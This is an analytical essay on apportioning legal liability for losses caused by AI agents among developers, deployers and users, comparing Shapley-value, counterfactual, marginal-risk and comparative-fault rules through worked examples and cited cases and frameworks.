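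When the parties are weighted equally, the size of the last loss doesn't affect the ranking. The developer pays more than the deployer by the amount of the first instalment, and the deployer pays more than the user by half of the second. If the manager had approved a third payment of $600,000, the shares would be $245,000, $215,000 and $200,000, so the user would still pay least. Developers usually come first in AI supply chains, so in chains like this one the unweighted rule never charges the developer less than any firm or person that used its model.

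The definition is also fairly narrow. Asbestos cases develop over time too, but they do not fit it, because later exposures would still raise a worker's risk of disease if one firm's exposure were removed. The roofing case would not fit it either if the manager would have approved the $60,000 payment to the wrong company whatever the deployer did, and the harm function would then need different values.

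### Rival rules for the same chain

Ferey and Dehez compare the Shapley value with three other rules that add up. One is equal division. Another starts by charging each party for the harm that its act added to everyone else's, then corrects the total by the same amount for every party. The third, the nucleolus, makes the most dissatisfied group as little dissatisfied as possible, then the next most dissatisfied, and so on. Their formulas give the following shares for the three instalments:

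| Rule | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | $65,000 | $35,000 | $20,000 |
| Equal division | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Added harm, corrected equally | $70,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Nucleolus | $60,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

Only the Shapley value satisfies upstream independence, which means that what a party pays does not depend on losses that earlier parties caused. The user owes $20,000 whether the first two instalments came to $60,000 or $6 million. Under the rule that corrects equally, a larger second instalment lowers the user's bill. If the second instalment had been $90,000, the user would have received $10,000, even though the user approved a payment to the wrong company.

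Ferey and Dehez also prove that, for these chains, the Shapley value is the only rule that divides the whole harm, has upstream independence, and charges a party that causes no immediate loss the same as the next party in line. The last condition is equal treatment again, because two such neighbours add the same amount of harm to any group they join. These conditions make a better legal argument than the general axioms because a judge can assess each one directly. However, they still support equal shares between parties who may have behaved very differently.

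### Weights for misconduct

The weighted Shapley value, which also goes back to Shapley's 1953 paper, drops equal treatment. Each party gets a weight, and the parties on whom a loss depended share it in proportion to their weights. Ferey and Dehez use the weights to represent degrees of misconduct.

Suppose a court decides that the user's approval of a payment with the wrong name on the screen was four times as bad as the developer's or the deployer's conduct. The weights for developer, deployer and user are 1:1:4. The developer still bears the first instalment alone, and splits the second equally with the deployer because their weights are equal. Of the third, the developer pays $10,000, the deployer $10,000 and the user $40,000. In total, the developer pays $55,000, the deployer $25,000 and the user $40,000.

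Dehez explains that a weighted value is still an average over orders, but parties with larger weights are more likely to come last. The user now comes last two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. Its carelessness adds $60,000 when it comes last and nothing otherwise, so its average doubles from $20,000 to $40,000.

If weights are to represent misconduct, raising a party's weight should never reduce what it owes. In some games it does, but Dehez reports a proof that this cannot happen in convex games, where a party never adds less by joining a larger group. Sequential liability games and the base case are both convex, so neither has this problem.

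A party given zero weight may still owe damages. If the court thought the developer's conduct was trivial compared with the others' and gave it zero weight, the developer would still owe $30,000 for the first instalment, because nobody else's act contributed to that loss. A deployer or user given zero weight would owe nothing.

The weighted value is less useful in the base case. The whole $120,000 depended on all three parties, so weights of 1:1:4 produce shares of $20,000, $20,000 and $80,000. The harm function only identifies who was involved, so a court that divided the loss by fault alone would reach the same figures. The method is more useful when the loss comes in parts.

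### The two steps of the Restatement

Ferey and Dehez claim that American law already works this way. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability*, which the American Law Institute published in 2000 to summarise and clarify the law for courts, recommends two steps. The judge or jury first divides the damages by causation into parts that cannot be divided further. For each part, they then assign percentages of responsibility that add up to 100. In the roofing case, the first step would separate the three instalments and the second would set the weights.

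Doing both steps at once can give a very different answer. If a jury applied weights of 1:1:4 to the full $120,000, the user would owe $80,000, although only $60,000 went missing after the manager's mistake. The developer would owe $20,000, less than the client had lost through the developer's fault before anyone else did anything wrong. The *Restatement* criticises the one-step method because a party can end up paying for more harm than it caused.

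An English case follows the two steps closely. Mrs Webb had a weak leg and knee from childhood polio. In 1994 she fell in the forecourt of Barclays Bank, her employer, which had negligently failed to maintain it. A hospital trust then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated above the knee. Barclays settled with her for £165,953 and sought a contribution from the trust. In 2001 the Court of Appeal put the loss from the fall at £53,945 and the loss from the amputation at £112,008. It held the bank 25% responsible for the amputation and the trust 75%. The bank's share was therefore £81,947 and the trust's £84,006. With equal weights, the bank would have borne £109,949.

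Ferey and Dehez call the court's logic exactly that of a weighted Shapley value. That is true, but it would have been true of any percentages the court chose, because some set of weights reproduces any result in which the bank pays for the fall and the two share the cost of the amputation. The case is good evidence that courts separate losses by causation before they compare fault, but little evidence that they follow the Shapley value in particular.

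The weighted Shapley value also matches the *Restatement* less closely when there are three parties, because a jury may assign different percentages for each part of the damages, whereas the weighted Shapley value uses one set of weights throughout. Suppose a jury splits the second instalment equally between developer and deployer, but splits the third 10:50:40 among developer, deployer and user because the deployer had by then ignored the alert for months. The developer owes $51,000, the deployer $45,000 and the user $24,000. A weighted Shapley value reproduces these totals only with weights of about 19, 41 and 40, which are not the jury's percentages for either instalment. The two methods match exactly only when the parties' relative fault stays the same from one loss to the next.

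### Divisions that nobody can object to

Any set of weights gives a division that lies in what game theorists call the core. Ferey and Dehez define the core for liability by two conditions. Every group of parties must pay at least the harm it would have caused without the others, and no group may pay more than the harm its participation added. The conditions are equivalent when the shares add up to the whole harm, because one group's minimum then sets the maximum for the remaining parties combined.

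In the roofing chain, the developer must pay between $30,000 and $120,000, the deployer no more than $90,000 and the user no more than $60,000. The shares of $65,000, $35,000 and $20,000 fall within these limits, as do the weighted shares of $55,000, $25,000 and $40,000. The one-step division charges the user more than $60,000 and the developer less than $30,000.

Courts have enforced the upper limit, as in *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932). A boy lost his balance on a high bridge beam and began to fall towards the rocks. He grabbed wires that the electric company had negligently left exposed, and died. The court limited the company's liability to what his prospects were worth once he was falling, because the fall would have seriously injured or killed him anyway.

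For sequential liability games, the core and the set of weighted Shapley values are the same. Every unobjectionable division therefore corresponds to some view of the parties' relative misconduct, and a judge who picks one reveals that view. If a proposed settlement would have the user pay $54,000 of the $120,000, the other side could point out in court that this treats the user as bearing 90% of the responsibility for the last loss.

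In the base case, however, the core allows any division that adds up to the whole loss, including one in which the user pays everything. When either of two acts would have caused the whole loss, no division satisfies both conditions, but the Shapley value still gives an answer. Ferey and Dehez acknowledge that a fair division after the event may not give the parties the best incentives beforehand.

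### Counting the ways a party was necessary

Braham and van Hees use the NESS test to derive a different set of shares. They look at every group of actual acts that was sufficient for the outcome, and count how many of these groups would not have been sufficient without a given party's acts. The party's share is its count divided by the sum of everyone's counts, so the shares add up to 1.

Their example is a committee of five that adopts a proposal if member 1 votes for it or at least three of the other four do. All five vote in favour. Member 1's vote is critical in 11 groups: alone, with any one colleague, or with any two. Each of the others is critical in 3 groups. The total for all five members is 23, so member 1's share is 11/23, or about 48%, and each of the others' is 3/23, or about 13%. The Shapley value gives member 1 a share of 60% and the others 10% each, because it gives more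 weight to joining very small or very large groups.

The shares depend on which groups are counted. The usual version of the NESS test considers only minimal groups, those with no unnecessary members. Member 1 then belongs to just one group and each other member belongs to three, so the shares become 1/13 and 3/13. Member 1 now has the smallest share, despite being able to pass the proposal alone. Braham and van Hees therefore reject the minimality requirement when measuring degrees of causation.

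In the base case, Braham and van Hees's measure gives the same shares as the Shapley value, because the only sufficient group contains all three parties and each is critical to it once. It also gives the same shares for the roofing chain when applied to each instalment separately. The two methods differ when several overlapping groups could have produced the same harm. Braham and van Hees also count each of a party's acts separately, which affects the shares when one firm takes over another's activities.

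They distinguish these shares from moral responsibility. In one of their examples, a junior officer orders soldiers to execute a prisoner of war while a senior officer, who could have overridden the order, stays silent. The two have equal causal shares, but the senior officer is more responsible because he had the authority to stop the execution. Causal shares, like the unweighted Shapley value, are a guide to responsibility only when the parties' conduct was about equally culpable.

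Some philosophers doubt that causation comes in degrees. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* that rival measures of causal contribution give very different results and that there is no clear reason to prefer one. They think we can explain differences in culpability without such measures. If one person pollutes a lake heavily with chemicals and another adds a single drop, the first is more culpable because they caused more pollution, and we need not call them "more of a cause".

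This works well for the first roofing instalment, a loss the developer alone caused. It does not help divide the base case, where all three parties caused the same $120,000, so a court still has to use some other quantity there, such as fault. But the criticism is a good reason to treat the Shapley value as a fair way to share a bill, a use that needs only the axioms, and not as a measure of how much each party caused.

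### Moves and information

A harm function leaves out when the parties acted and what they knew. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, include both by representing events as a tree of moves, which also records what each player can tell apart when choosing. They then ask which groups could have prevented the outcome, in three senses:

- Forward responsibility: the group had a plan at the start that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did.
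- Strategic backward responsibility: at some point in what actually happened, the group could have guaranteed prevention, given what it knew.
- Causal backward responsibility: the group would have prevented the outcome by acting differently while the others kept to their actual strategies, even if it had no way of knowing this.

For each sense of responsibility, a group gets a value of 1 if it contains a group that is responsible in that sense, and 0 otherwise. These values define a game, and a player's "responsibility value" is their Shapley value in that game.

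Suppose a prisoner dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires another gun that is already loaded. Guard 3 can see what the other two have done. Guard 3 and at least one of the others must cooperate to guarantee the prisoner's survival from the start, so the forward values are 2/3 for guard 3 and 1/6 each for guards 1 and 2. Now suppose guard 1 loads, guard 2 does not fire and guard 3 does. Guard 3 alone could have saved the prisoner at the end, so his strategic value is 1. But if he fired only because guard 1's loading prompted him to, the causal values are 1/2 each for guards 1 and 3.

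That last result is useful for AI supply chains, where one party's conduct often depends on another's. A deployer might have removed the confirmation step only because the developer had advertised the model as safe without it. The causal version can then assign the developer responsibility for influencing the deployer as well as for the fault itself.

The Shapley value differs most clearly from Chockler and Halpern's measure in the forward case. Their measure uses only the smallest set of changes, so its equivalent here would give each of the three guards 1/2, even though guard 3 belongs to both of the groups that could save the prisoner. The survey *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) explains that all such groups count because a party with more ways to change the outcome depends less on any particular partner. The Shapley value also counts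 only players' choices, which makes it harder to change the result by adding variables for intermediate events, such as whose rock hit the bottle.

In the base case, all three versions give each party 1/3. The strategic version's result is more surprising, because the user did not know about the model's fault and had a degree of blame of 0 on Chockler and Halpern's account. But the user could have guaranteed a correct payment by typing the account number, whatever the model was like. In this framework, ignorance excuses a party only if the missing information would have affected which option was safe. It does not matter how likely the party thought an accident was, so the user's small slip counts as much as the developer's decision to release a model that it knew would guess.

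### Parties that did nothing wrong

The Shapley value can also charge a party more for contributing more to the joint task. Suppose a cloud company ran the agent's servers, which worked perfectly, and none of the three instalments could have left the account without them. If the baseline is not taking part at all, the company was necessary for every loss, and it would owe half of the first instalment, a third of the second and a quarter of the third, or $40,000 in all. If it had hosted only the last payment, it would owe $15,000.

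The harm function should count only wrongful acts, as it does with Ferey and Dehez's baseline of careful conduct. A careful cloud company would have run its servers the same way, so this one adds no harm to any group and owes nothing. The other parties' shares return to $65,000, $35,000 and $20,000.

This answers the objection, but the Shapley value still cannot replace a judgement about fault. Someone has to decide what each party should have done before the harm function can be defined. Courts do this in product liability cases. When a man lost his fingers in a corn-harvesting machine that had no emergency stop, the question was how badly he would have been injured if the same machine had one. It is much less clear what the non-defective version of a language model would be.

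A similar problem appears in work on AI agents that cooperate. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares several rules for dividing the shortfall between what a team achieved and the best it could have achieved. It shows that under the Shapley value, an agent can receive more blame for making a better choice.

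For example, suppose a developer's faulty model will cause $100,000 in mistaken payments. The deployer can hire a reviewer for $40,000 who will prevent $45,000 of that, which reduces the total cost to $95,000. With a repaired model, there would be no mistakes and no need for a reviewer. If the deployer does not hire the reviewer, its Shapley share of the shortfall is $2,500, half of the $5,000 it could have saved by itself. If it does, its share is $20,000, even though hiring the reviewer was the best it could do with a faulty model. This is because in half of the orders the model is repaired first, and the $40,000 spent on the reviewer is then wasted.

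Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. One agent moved an actor around a grid, and another could override it for a penalty, using a prediction of how the first agent would behave. The overseeing agent's Shapley blame was not lowest when its prediction was correct. They also proved that the problem extends beyond the Shapley value. No rule can assign the whole shortfall, blame equal contributors equally, assign no blame to agents that never contribute to the shortfall, and also guarantee that an agent's blame never rises when it performs better. Their alternative leaves part of the shortfall unassigned, which may be acceptable for evaluating software but would leave an injured client without full compensation.

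Counting only wrongful acts also helps here. Hiring a reviewer for a faulty model is not negligent, so a deployer that does so owes nothing, and the developer is liable for the rest. The problem can still arise when both of a party's options fall below the legal standard but one is less bad than the other.

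## Charging each party for the difference it made

To find a party's Shapley value, one averages the harm it adds to every possible group of the others. A simpler rule looks at only one group, which is everybody else as they actually behaved. The party pays the difference between the harm that happened and the harm that would have happened if it alone had kept to its baseline:

charge to party i = v(all parties) − v(all parties except i)

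In the base case, the client lost $120,000 and would have lost nothing if the developer had repaired the model, so the developer's charge is $120,000. The deployer's and the user's charges are also $120,000 each, for the same reason. The three charges total $360,000, three times the loss.

### The case for the rule

The main argument is that nobody should be held responsible for harm that would have happened anyway. Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, take an example from another volume of the *Restatement*. Ken drives at 57 miles per hour where the limit is 50 and hits Melanie, a pedestrian. He is liable for speeding only if he would have missed her, or hurt her less, at 50. Otherwise his speeding made no difference to her injuries, though it may still deserve a fine.

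The rule also needs much less guesswork than the Shapley value. For each party, a court has to imagine only one alternative history, in which that party behaved differently and everyone else did what the evidence shows. Ten parties would require ten such histories. Calculating their Shapley values could require the court to estimate the harm under 1,022 combinations of their behavior, most of them far from what happened.

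The total of $360,000 is a serious defect only if the charges are meant to be shares of a single loss. On the counterfactual view, each charge measures how much harm that party could have prevented. The developer could have prevented all of the harm, so cutting its charge to $40,000 would understate the effect of its carelessness.

The client also does not have to receive $360,000. Lando and Schweizer describe but-for causation in tort law as limiting an injurer's liability to the difference its negligence made. Three parties can each face a limit of $120,000 while the client recovers $120,000 only once. In the roofing chain, the limits equal the core's upper limits and total $270,000.

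Some other rule then has to decide what each party pays below its limit.

If each party paid its full charge, the extra $240,000 would be a fine and would have to go to someone other than the client. The charges can also be too low, since both are zero when either of two acts would have caused the whole loss on its own.

### Careful, absent or replaced

Every charge depends on the baseline, as Lando and Schweizer illustrate with a cricket ground. Due care requires a ten-foot wall, the owner builds a nine-foot one, and a ball flies over at more than ten feet and causes damage. If the baseline is careful conduct, the owner owes nothing, because the ball would have cleared a ten-foot wall too. If the baseline is not acting at all, there would have been no cricket and no damage, so the owner pays for everything.

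Lando and Schweizer report near agreement among scholars that courts use the careful baseline. But a court may be unable to tell what would have happened if a party had been careful. In their example, two firms are each allowed to emit 10 units of pollution. Firm A emits 15 and firm B emits 25, and the harm in dollars is the square of the total, or $1,600. If A had emitted only 10 units, the harm would have been $1,225, so A's charge is $375. If nobody can establish that figure, a court may ask what would have happened if A had emitted nothing. The harm would then have been $625, and A's charge rises to $975. If nobody can establish that figure either, A may be liable, together with B, for the whole $1,600.

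A's conduct is the same each time, and only the evidence is worse. Under the *Restatement*, once the victim has proved that a defendant's negligence caused some of the damage, the defendant must produce the evidence for dividing it. An AI company that cannot show how a careful version of its model would have behaved could therefore face the largest of these charges.

A party may also have had several ways to be careful. Lando and Schweizer cite the legal scholar Grady's example of someone who drowns in a pool. A fence would have prevented the death, but nobody can show that lifeguards would have. If hiring lifeguards would have counted as due care, the owner escapes liability under the careful baseline. Grady would hold the owner liable if the fence was worth its cost. Similarly, a developer could have repaired its model or only warned deployers about it, and these precautions would have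 prevented different losses.

With AI models, it is often tempting to use a rival's model as a third baseline, because a customer who could not buy one model would usually buy another. Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers for a year and loses $100,000 in payments to the wrong payees. A carefully built version of the model would have lost $40,000. The wholesaler's clerks would have lost $10,000 if they had made the payments themselves. A rival's model would have lost $85,000.

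| Baseline for the developer | Loss under the baseline | Developer's charge |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the model carefully | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Releases nothing, and clerks make the payments | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| A rival supplies the model instead | $85,000 | $15,000 |

The ranking of these charges can change. If the clerks would have lost $130,000, the developer's charge on the second baseline is minus $30,000, because even its careless model led to smaller losses than the clerks would have. Its charge on the careful baseline is still $60,000. A developer can thus reduce harm overall and still have caused harm that it should have prevented.

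The careful baseline seems best for compensation because it isolates what the developer did wrong. The no-release baseline suits activities so dangerous that whoever undertakes them should pay for the consequences, even if they were careful. The replacement baseline is useful for predicting whether a release will make the world worse, but it is a poor defence after the harm has happened. If the wholesaler had bought the rival's model and lost $85,000, the rival would have owed nothing under this baseline, because the first developer's model would have caused an even larger loss.

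### Marginal risk in model releases

AI policy has a version of the but-for test, called marginal risk, for use before any harm has happened. The marginal risk of releasing a model is the expected harm with the model available minus the expected harm with only the tools people already have.

The idea comes from the debate over open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are widely available. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), an earlier policy brief had invited practitioners to compare the risk of open models with that of closed models or pre-existing technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed this into six steps:

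1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of what open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Leaving out the second step can make a model look more dangerous than it is. An open language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but people can also find such information on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They concluded only that those six studies could not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong.

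In their two examples, they judged the marginal risk low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of people made without their consent. Photoshop and simpler face-swapping tools already existed, but users could adapt open models to produce images of a particular person, non-experts could use the adapted models, and many of the models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone.

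A low estimate can go out of date quickly. The estimate for software vulnerabilities assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra is a closed model, so its abilities do not show how much open models add, but they weaken the assumption.

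Evidence about the comparison is still limited. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the counterfactual risk of open models relative to closed ones as unclear. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. It adds that a comparison at release cannot show how much harm will follow, since users may later bypass a model's safeguards or remove them through further training.

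Marginal risk also covers only part of what a court would need. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also note the lack of established norms for dividing responsibility for safety between the developer and the user of an open model. They recommend that developers state which precautions they have taken and which they are leaving to others. Such a statement would help establish each party's careful baseline if something later went wrong.

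### Marginal risk in developers' safety frameworks

Large developers now use similar comparisons to decide which safeguards their models need. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets its thresholds for weapons by how much "uplift" a model provides towards carrying out a threat. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tests whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with having unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal obligations, uses the same 2021 baseline.

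The *Preparedness Framework* uses a different baseline when another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only after rigorously confirming that this has happened. It must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework. OpenAI was still applying the framework to Astra in September.

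Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, also takes competitors into account, in an appendix of commitments related to them. Holden Karnofsky, writing about version 3.0 in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's regular risk reports are meant to be candid about a model's absolute risk even when the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. Publishing both the absolute and the marginal risk is sensible, because the absolute risk can be large even when the marginal risk is small.

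### The drifting baseline

Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each release adds 10 units of expected harm. A regulator objects only to releases that add more than 15. Each developer compares the world with its model to a world that contains only the earlier releases, and reports 10 units. All ten releases pass, and together they add 100 units of expected harm.

The arithmetic is correct at every step, and the ten figures add up to the total because each is the harm that a party adds in one particular order. The mistake is to apply a threshold to each release when the concern is about the sum. A single company could avoid the threshold in the same way by splitting a large release into ten small ones.

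A fixed baseline prevents this. With the second model, the total is already 20 units above the level before the first release, so that model fails the test. But a fixed baseline doesn't work for dividing the harm afterwards. The ten measurements would be 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. They would sum to 550, although the ten models together added only 100 units, and the last developer would answer for 90 units that the others had added. It makes sense to use a fixed baseline to decide when safeguards are necessary and a different one to decide who pays.

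OpenAI's 2021 baseline works in the first way. Its clause on rivals is more prone to drift, because a competitor's careless release raises the risk against which OpenAI judges its own change. The condition about overall risk limits each adjustment, but several adjustments that are each too small to be "meaningful" could still add up. Staying more protective than the other company does not prevent this if that company keeps lowering its standards. It helps that OpenAI's safety advisers count only other companies' deployments when they review the baseline risk, so OpenAI cannot use its own earlier releases to excuse the next one, though competitors can still use OpenAI's releases to excuse theirs.

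### A version for AI agents

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, by the computer scientists Jinwei Hu, Xinmiao Huang and colleagues, adapts the counterfactual view to AI agents. Their measure of a party's causal contribution is a difference in probability:

contribution = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, without the party's relevant decisions)

In the base case, each party's contribution is 1, since the loss was certain given all three careless acts and impossible if any one were missing. The contribution is smaller when a precaution is imperfect. If a confirmation screen catches only nine wrong payees in ten, the deployer's contribution is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

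The definition leaves the baseline partly open. Hu and colleagues imagine a change that "removes or neutralizes" the party's decisions while preserving its role. Neutralising a careless decision suggests replacing it with a careful one, whereas removing it could mean that the party did nothing. For the wholesaler's developer, the charge was $60,000 under the first baseline and $90,000 under the second.

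A party is responsible only if it contributed to the harm and a reasonably informed party in the same role should have foreseen that harm. Hu and colleagues chose this objective standard so that a company cannot escape responsibility by failing to test or document its product. The foreseeability condition is all or nothing, unlike Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame. A developer that should have expected a 1% chance of a loss meets it as fully as one that should have expected a 90% chance, provided that the smaller chance still counts as foreseeable.

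Three rules then turn contributions into shares:

- Proportionality: a party's share is proportional to its contribution if the harm was foreseeable to it, and zero otherwise.
- Completeness: the parties' shares and an institutional remainder add up to 1.
- Non-evasion: any party that made a positive and foreseeable contribution gets a share above zero.

The remainder belongs to institutions that failed to close the gap in responsibility when they could have, for example through standards, certification or compensation schemes.

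### The web-agent illustration

Hu and colleagues illustrate the scheme with WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on websites. They trained a monitor to sort the agent's behaviour into states and estimate the risk of failure in each. One warning state, with a risk of 0.510, is a search that does not fit the task. They trace it to the developer of the agent's search skill, who did not specify what the skill should retrieve. Another, with a risk of 0.434, is leaving the site for an outside search engine. They trace this to the platform operator, who did not restrict navigation. The agent's developer bears some responsibility for not testing the components together. The user bears almost none unless they authorised the behaviour or had been told of the risk, and institutions bear the rest.

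Hu and colleagues would calculate each party's share from weighted scores on dimensions such as standards and professional practice, though they don't give any party an actual number. They also require the shares to be proportional to causal contribution, but nothing in their scheme ensures that the two calculations agree.

The monitoring results are encouraging for a different purpose, preventing failures. On WebArena and three other benchmarks, the trained monitors ranked unfinished runs by their risk of failing soon much better than chance, and better than a language model without special training. Some warning states typically appeared a quarter of the way through a run, early enough for a deployer to stop the agent.

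Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that causal contribution can be estimated while an agent is running. However, the monitors only predict that a task is about to fail. Estimating a party's contribution also requires the probability of harm without that party's decisions, and the experiments did not change any party's decisions to measure it. A warning state may be only a symptom. The riskiest one on WebArena, at 0.857, is an early return to the homepage, which could be what an agent does once it is lost. In a customer-service benchmark, another warning state includes refusing an insurance request that the company's policy did not allow. The task was more likely to fail after such a refusal, but the refusal may have been correct.

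### How large is the remainder?

Completeness is supposed to make the shares precise, but the three rules leave the size of the institutional remainder almost entirely open. Proportionality means that each party's share is its foreseeable contribution multiplied by some constant, c. If K is the sum of the foreseeable contributions, then:

remainder = 1 − c × K

This is one equation with two unknowns, c and the remainder. Hu and colleagues define the remainder as whatever the parties' shares leave over, which is the same equation again. Non-evasion requires only that c is above zero. In the base case, if all three parties could have foreseen the loss, K is 3 and each of these divisions satisfies every rule:

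| Constant c | Each of the three parties | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | $40,000 | $0 |
| 1/6 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| 1/100 | $1,200 | $116,400 |

The rules determine the remainder only when no party made a foreseeable contribution. K is then zero, and institutions get the whole loss.

There are two obvious ways to set the constant. Suppose the user could not have foreseen the loss, so that only the developer's and the deployer's contributions count. The first way is to divide by the foreseeable contributions alone. The developer and the deployer would then owe $60,000 each, and institutions would owe nothing whenever at least one party had made a foreseeable contribution. The second is to divide by all three contributions and pass the user's third to institutions, so that the developer, the deployer and the institutions would owe $40,000 each.

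The second method fits the purpose of the remainder better, because it covers harm that someone contributed to but could not have foreseen. It still needs an institution to pay, and under Hu and colleagues' definition, institutions bear the remainder only if they had the authority and capacity to close the gap. If no regulator or standards body had any power over payment agents, the client would be left $40,000 short.

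## Dividing by fault, or holding each party liable for the whole

The rules so far use causation to decide how much each party owes. Courts more often use causation only to decide who is liable, and then divide the loss by comparing how badly the liable parties behaved. In the base case, a jury might assign 50% of the fault to the developer, which knew that its model guesses, and 30% to the deployer, which removed a safeguard. The user gave a careless instruction but didn't know about the model's flaw, so the jury might assign it 20%. The three would then owe $60,000, $36,000 and $24,000.

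### Whether causation comes in degrees

One reason to divide responsibility by fault is that causation may not come in degrees. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio argues for this in *More of a Cause?* (2020). She criticizes the view in the ethics of war that people who contribute more to an unjust threat are liable to suffer more harm when others avert it. If an act either is a cause or isn't, liability can't vary with the size of a person's causal contribution.

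Her position is easy to accept in the base case. The loss would not have happened without all three careless acts, and each was related to it in the same way. What the developer knew and how many other clients it put at risk don't change how its act led to this loss, though they are probably what anyone who feels it did "more" has in mind.

The position is harder to accept when the parties contribute different amounts. If one firm pours 50 units of a chemical into a salmon pond and another pours 30, it is natural to say the first did more to kill the fish. A sceptic can answer, as Baron and colleagues did about their polluted lake, that the first firm simply poured in more chemical.

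Other philosophers think causation does come in degrees. Michael Moore defends this view in *Causation and Responsibility* (2009) and holds that responsibility depends partly on the degree of causation. Alex Kaiserman, in *Partial Liability* (2017), argues that a defendant should be liable for a loss only to the degree that its wrongdoing contributed to causing it. He bases this on corrective justice, the idea that tort law exists to make wrongdoers repair the losses they wrongfully cause.

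Kaiserman's principle can hold even if causation is all or nothing. Three acts may together either cause a loss or not, yet differ in how much they contribute to it, just as players can contribute unequally to a team's win. The difficulty is measuring each contribution. Kaiserman's 2018 survey of the literature sorts the proposed measures into two families. One treats causes as things that make a difference to the outcome, and the other treats them as parts of a set of conditions that is enough for the outcome.

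Both approaches give equal shares in the base case. So even if causation comes in degrees, the jury still needs fault to explain why the developer should pay more than the user.

The dispute matters more when deciding how much the client can demand from one defendant. Richard Wright, who elaborated the NESS test, defended joint and several liability in a 1988 article, arguing that a party whose wrong caused the whole injury is responsible for all of it. On his view, the developer owes the client $120,000 because it caused a $120,000 loss. The 50% figure only compares the developer with the other defendants, so it matters when they divide the loss among themselves. On Kaiserman's principle, the developer contributed only part of what caused the loss, so making it pay the full amount charges it for what the others did.

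Wright is correct that the percentages are comparative. If the user had a good excuse and so was not at fault, the developer's share would rise from 50% to 62.5% even though its conduct was the same. Three trivial slips can produce the same percentages as three reckless acts. So a party with 20% of the fault is not necessarily 20% as responsible as it would have been alone.

Partial liability also seems to leave some victims without full compensation even when every defendant can pay. The similarity of the two company names contributed to the loss, and nobody is liable for that. If the similarity accounted for a tenth of the loss, the three defendants would together owe $108,000 and the client would bear the other $12,000.

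### When the user cannot pay

Comparative fault divides a loss among the parties, including the victim, according to how much each was at fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* gives an example in which a victim suffers a $100,000 injury and is 1% at fault, defendant A is 1% at fault and defendant B is 98% at fault. Under comparative fault, the victim can recover $99,000. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, the victim would recover nothing because of that 1% fault.

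Under proportionate liability, A owes $1,000 of the $99,000 and B owes $98,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect all $99,000 from A, who can then seek repayment from B. A's claim for repayment, which lawyers call contribution or recourse, is worth only as much as B can pay.

Suppose the user in the base case is bankrupt and pays nothing. The fault shares are still 50, 30 and 20%, so $24,000 has to fall on someone else. The final bills depend on the rule:

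| Rule | Client bears | Developer pays | Deployer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | $24,000 | $60,000 | $36,000 |
| Joint and several, client collects from developer | $0 | $84,000 | $36,000 |
| Joint and several, client collects from deployer | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Joint and several, shortfall divided by fault | $0 | $75,000 | $45,000 |

In the second and third rows, the defendant that paid the client can recover only the other solvent defendant's own share, so whichever company the client happens to pursue also bears the user's $24,000. In the last row, the loss no longer depends on the client's choice, because the shortfall is split 50:30, adding $15,000 to the developer's share and $9,000 to the deployer's.

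Some American states compromise by making a defendant jointly liable only if its fault reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 51%, the developer in the base case falls just short, and the result is the same as under proportionate liability. If the jury had chosen 51, 30 and 19%, the developer would be liable for the user's share as well as its own. That one-point increase in its fault would raise its final bill from $60,000 to $84,000.

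The *Restatement* does not endorse a rule and sets out five alternatives for states to choose from. The argument for joint and several liability is strongest when the victim is blameless, as in the base case. Someone has to bear the user's share if the user is bankrupt, and the developer and the deployer each did something wrong without which the client would have lost nothing.

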